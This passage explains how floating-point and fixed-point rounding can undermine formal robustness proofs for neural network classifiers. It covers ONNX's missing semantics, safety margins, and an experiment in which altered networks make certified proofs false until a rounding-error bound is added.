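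With saturation, the result of a sum again depends on the order of the additions. In the format ⟨4,6⟩, where the largest integer is 511, 511 − 511 + 64 gives 64, but 511 + 64 − 511 gives 0 because 511 + 64 saturates at 511. The trick that Zombori and colleagues used therefore also works in saturating integer arithmetic if the verifier and the device add in different orders.

### Which level to verify

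Cordeiro and colleagues argue that researchers should ideally verify the actual programs, "and not their idealised descriptions". They consider it equally acceptable to verify a description and then ensure that the guarantee also holds for the implementation.

One obstacle they identify is that ONNX, the format most verifiers read, has no formal definition of what its operations compute. Its documentation describes convolution in a single sentence and refers to NumPy, PyTorch or TensorFlow for the details of several operations. Two programs can therefore follow the same ONNX file and compute different numbers.

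Zombori and colleagues think that a reliable verifier must take into account every detail of the implementation, including the order of operations. They acknowledge that each proof would then hold for only one implementation. On parallel hardware that can group the terms of a sum in many ways, the proof would have to cover all of them.

Another approach keeps the real-valued proof and adds a safety margin. In its simplest version, one would prove robustness for changes of up to 0.1 but claim it only for changes of up to 0.09999. Jia and Rinard reject this because the margin of 0.00001 is not based on the size of the rounding errors. Someone who controls the network can make those errors much larger.

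Murray tested how much protection a margin gives in practice, using a certifier based on Lipschitz constants. It calculates the fastest rate L at which the winning class can lose its lead as the input changes. If the lead is larger than L · ε, no input change of size ε can alter the class. The certifier had been checked with a proof assistant and made no rounding errors of its own, but it assumed that the network computes with real numbers.

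Murray searched the neighbourhood of every certified test image for three normally trained networks and found no image that the single-precision network classified differently. Counterexamples appeared only near specially chosen points, at distances between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, compared with the usual 0.141 to 0.3 for these networks.

Murray then added a constant of one million or more to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracted its effect in the output layer. In real arithmetic this changes almost nothing. But near one million, neighbouring single-precision numbers are 1/16 apart, so an activation of 0.30 becomes 0.3125 after the program adds and subtracts the constant. The certifier's proofs stayed the same, but 24 of them were now false for the MNIST network, 204 for a network that classifies clothing and 370 for the CIFAR-10 network. The altered networks lost less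 than two percentage points of accuracy.

A margin therefore has to come from the network's own weights. For a weighted sum of n products, Murray uses a standard bound on the rounding error, which apart from a tiny term for numbers close to 0 is

((1 + u)^n − 1) · Σ |wᵢxᵢ|

where u is 2^(−24) in single precision. The bound holds for any order of additions. For a neuron with 784 inputs, the factor in front of the sum is about 0.000047. Murray carries these errors through the layers and certifies an image only if the lead exceeds L · ε plus the total possible error. The new certifier rejected every false proof from the earlier tests. The following figures show how many test images it certified:

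| Network | Real arithmetic assumed | With rounding bound | With bound tightened by measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Clothing | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The measurements come from running the network in double precision before deployment. Certifying an image takes a few milliseconds on a laptop, and the smallest of the three networks has 216,000 parameters. These results support real-valued proofs with a margin, but only for networks with precise arithmetic. In half precision, a 16-bit floating-point format, the method certified nothing. It also excludes sigmoid and tanh because it assumes activation functions add no rounding error. It does not cover special-purpose accelerators.

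The two-neuron network's exact output stays at least 0.03 above the required 2.52 in the usual input box. This margin covers rounding in single precision, which changes the output by less than 0.000002 in any order of evaluation, so the real-valued proof also holds for the program. The margin is too small for fixed-point arithmetic with six fraction bits and inputs rounded down, where the program can violate the requirement, as an earlier section showed. A verifier that analyses the integer arithmetic can find this violation, which the real-valued proof cannot reveal.
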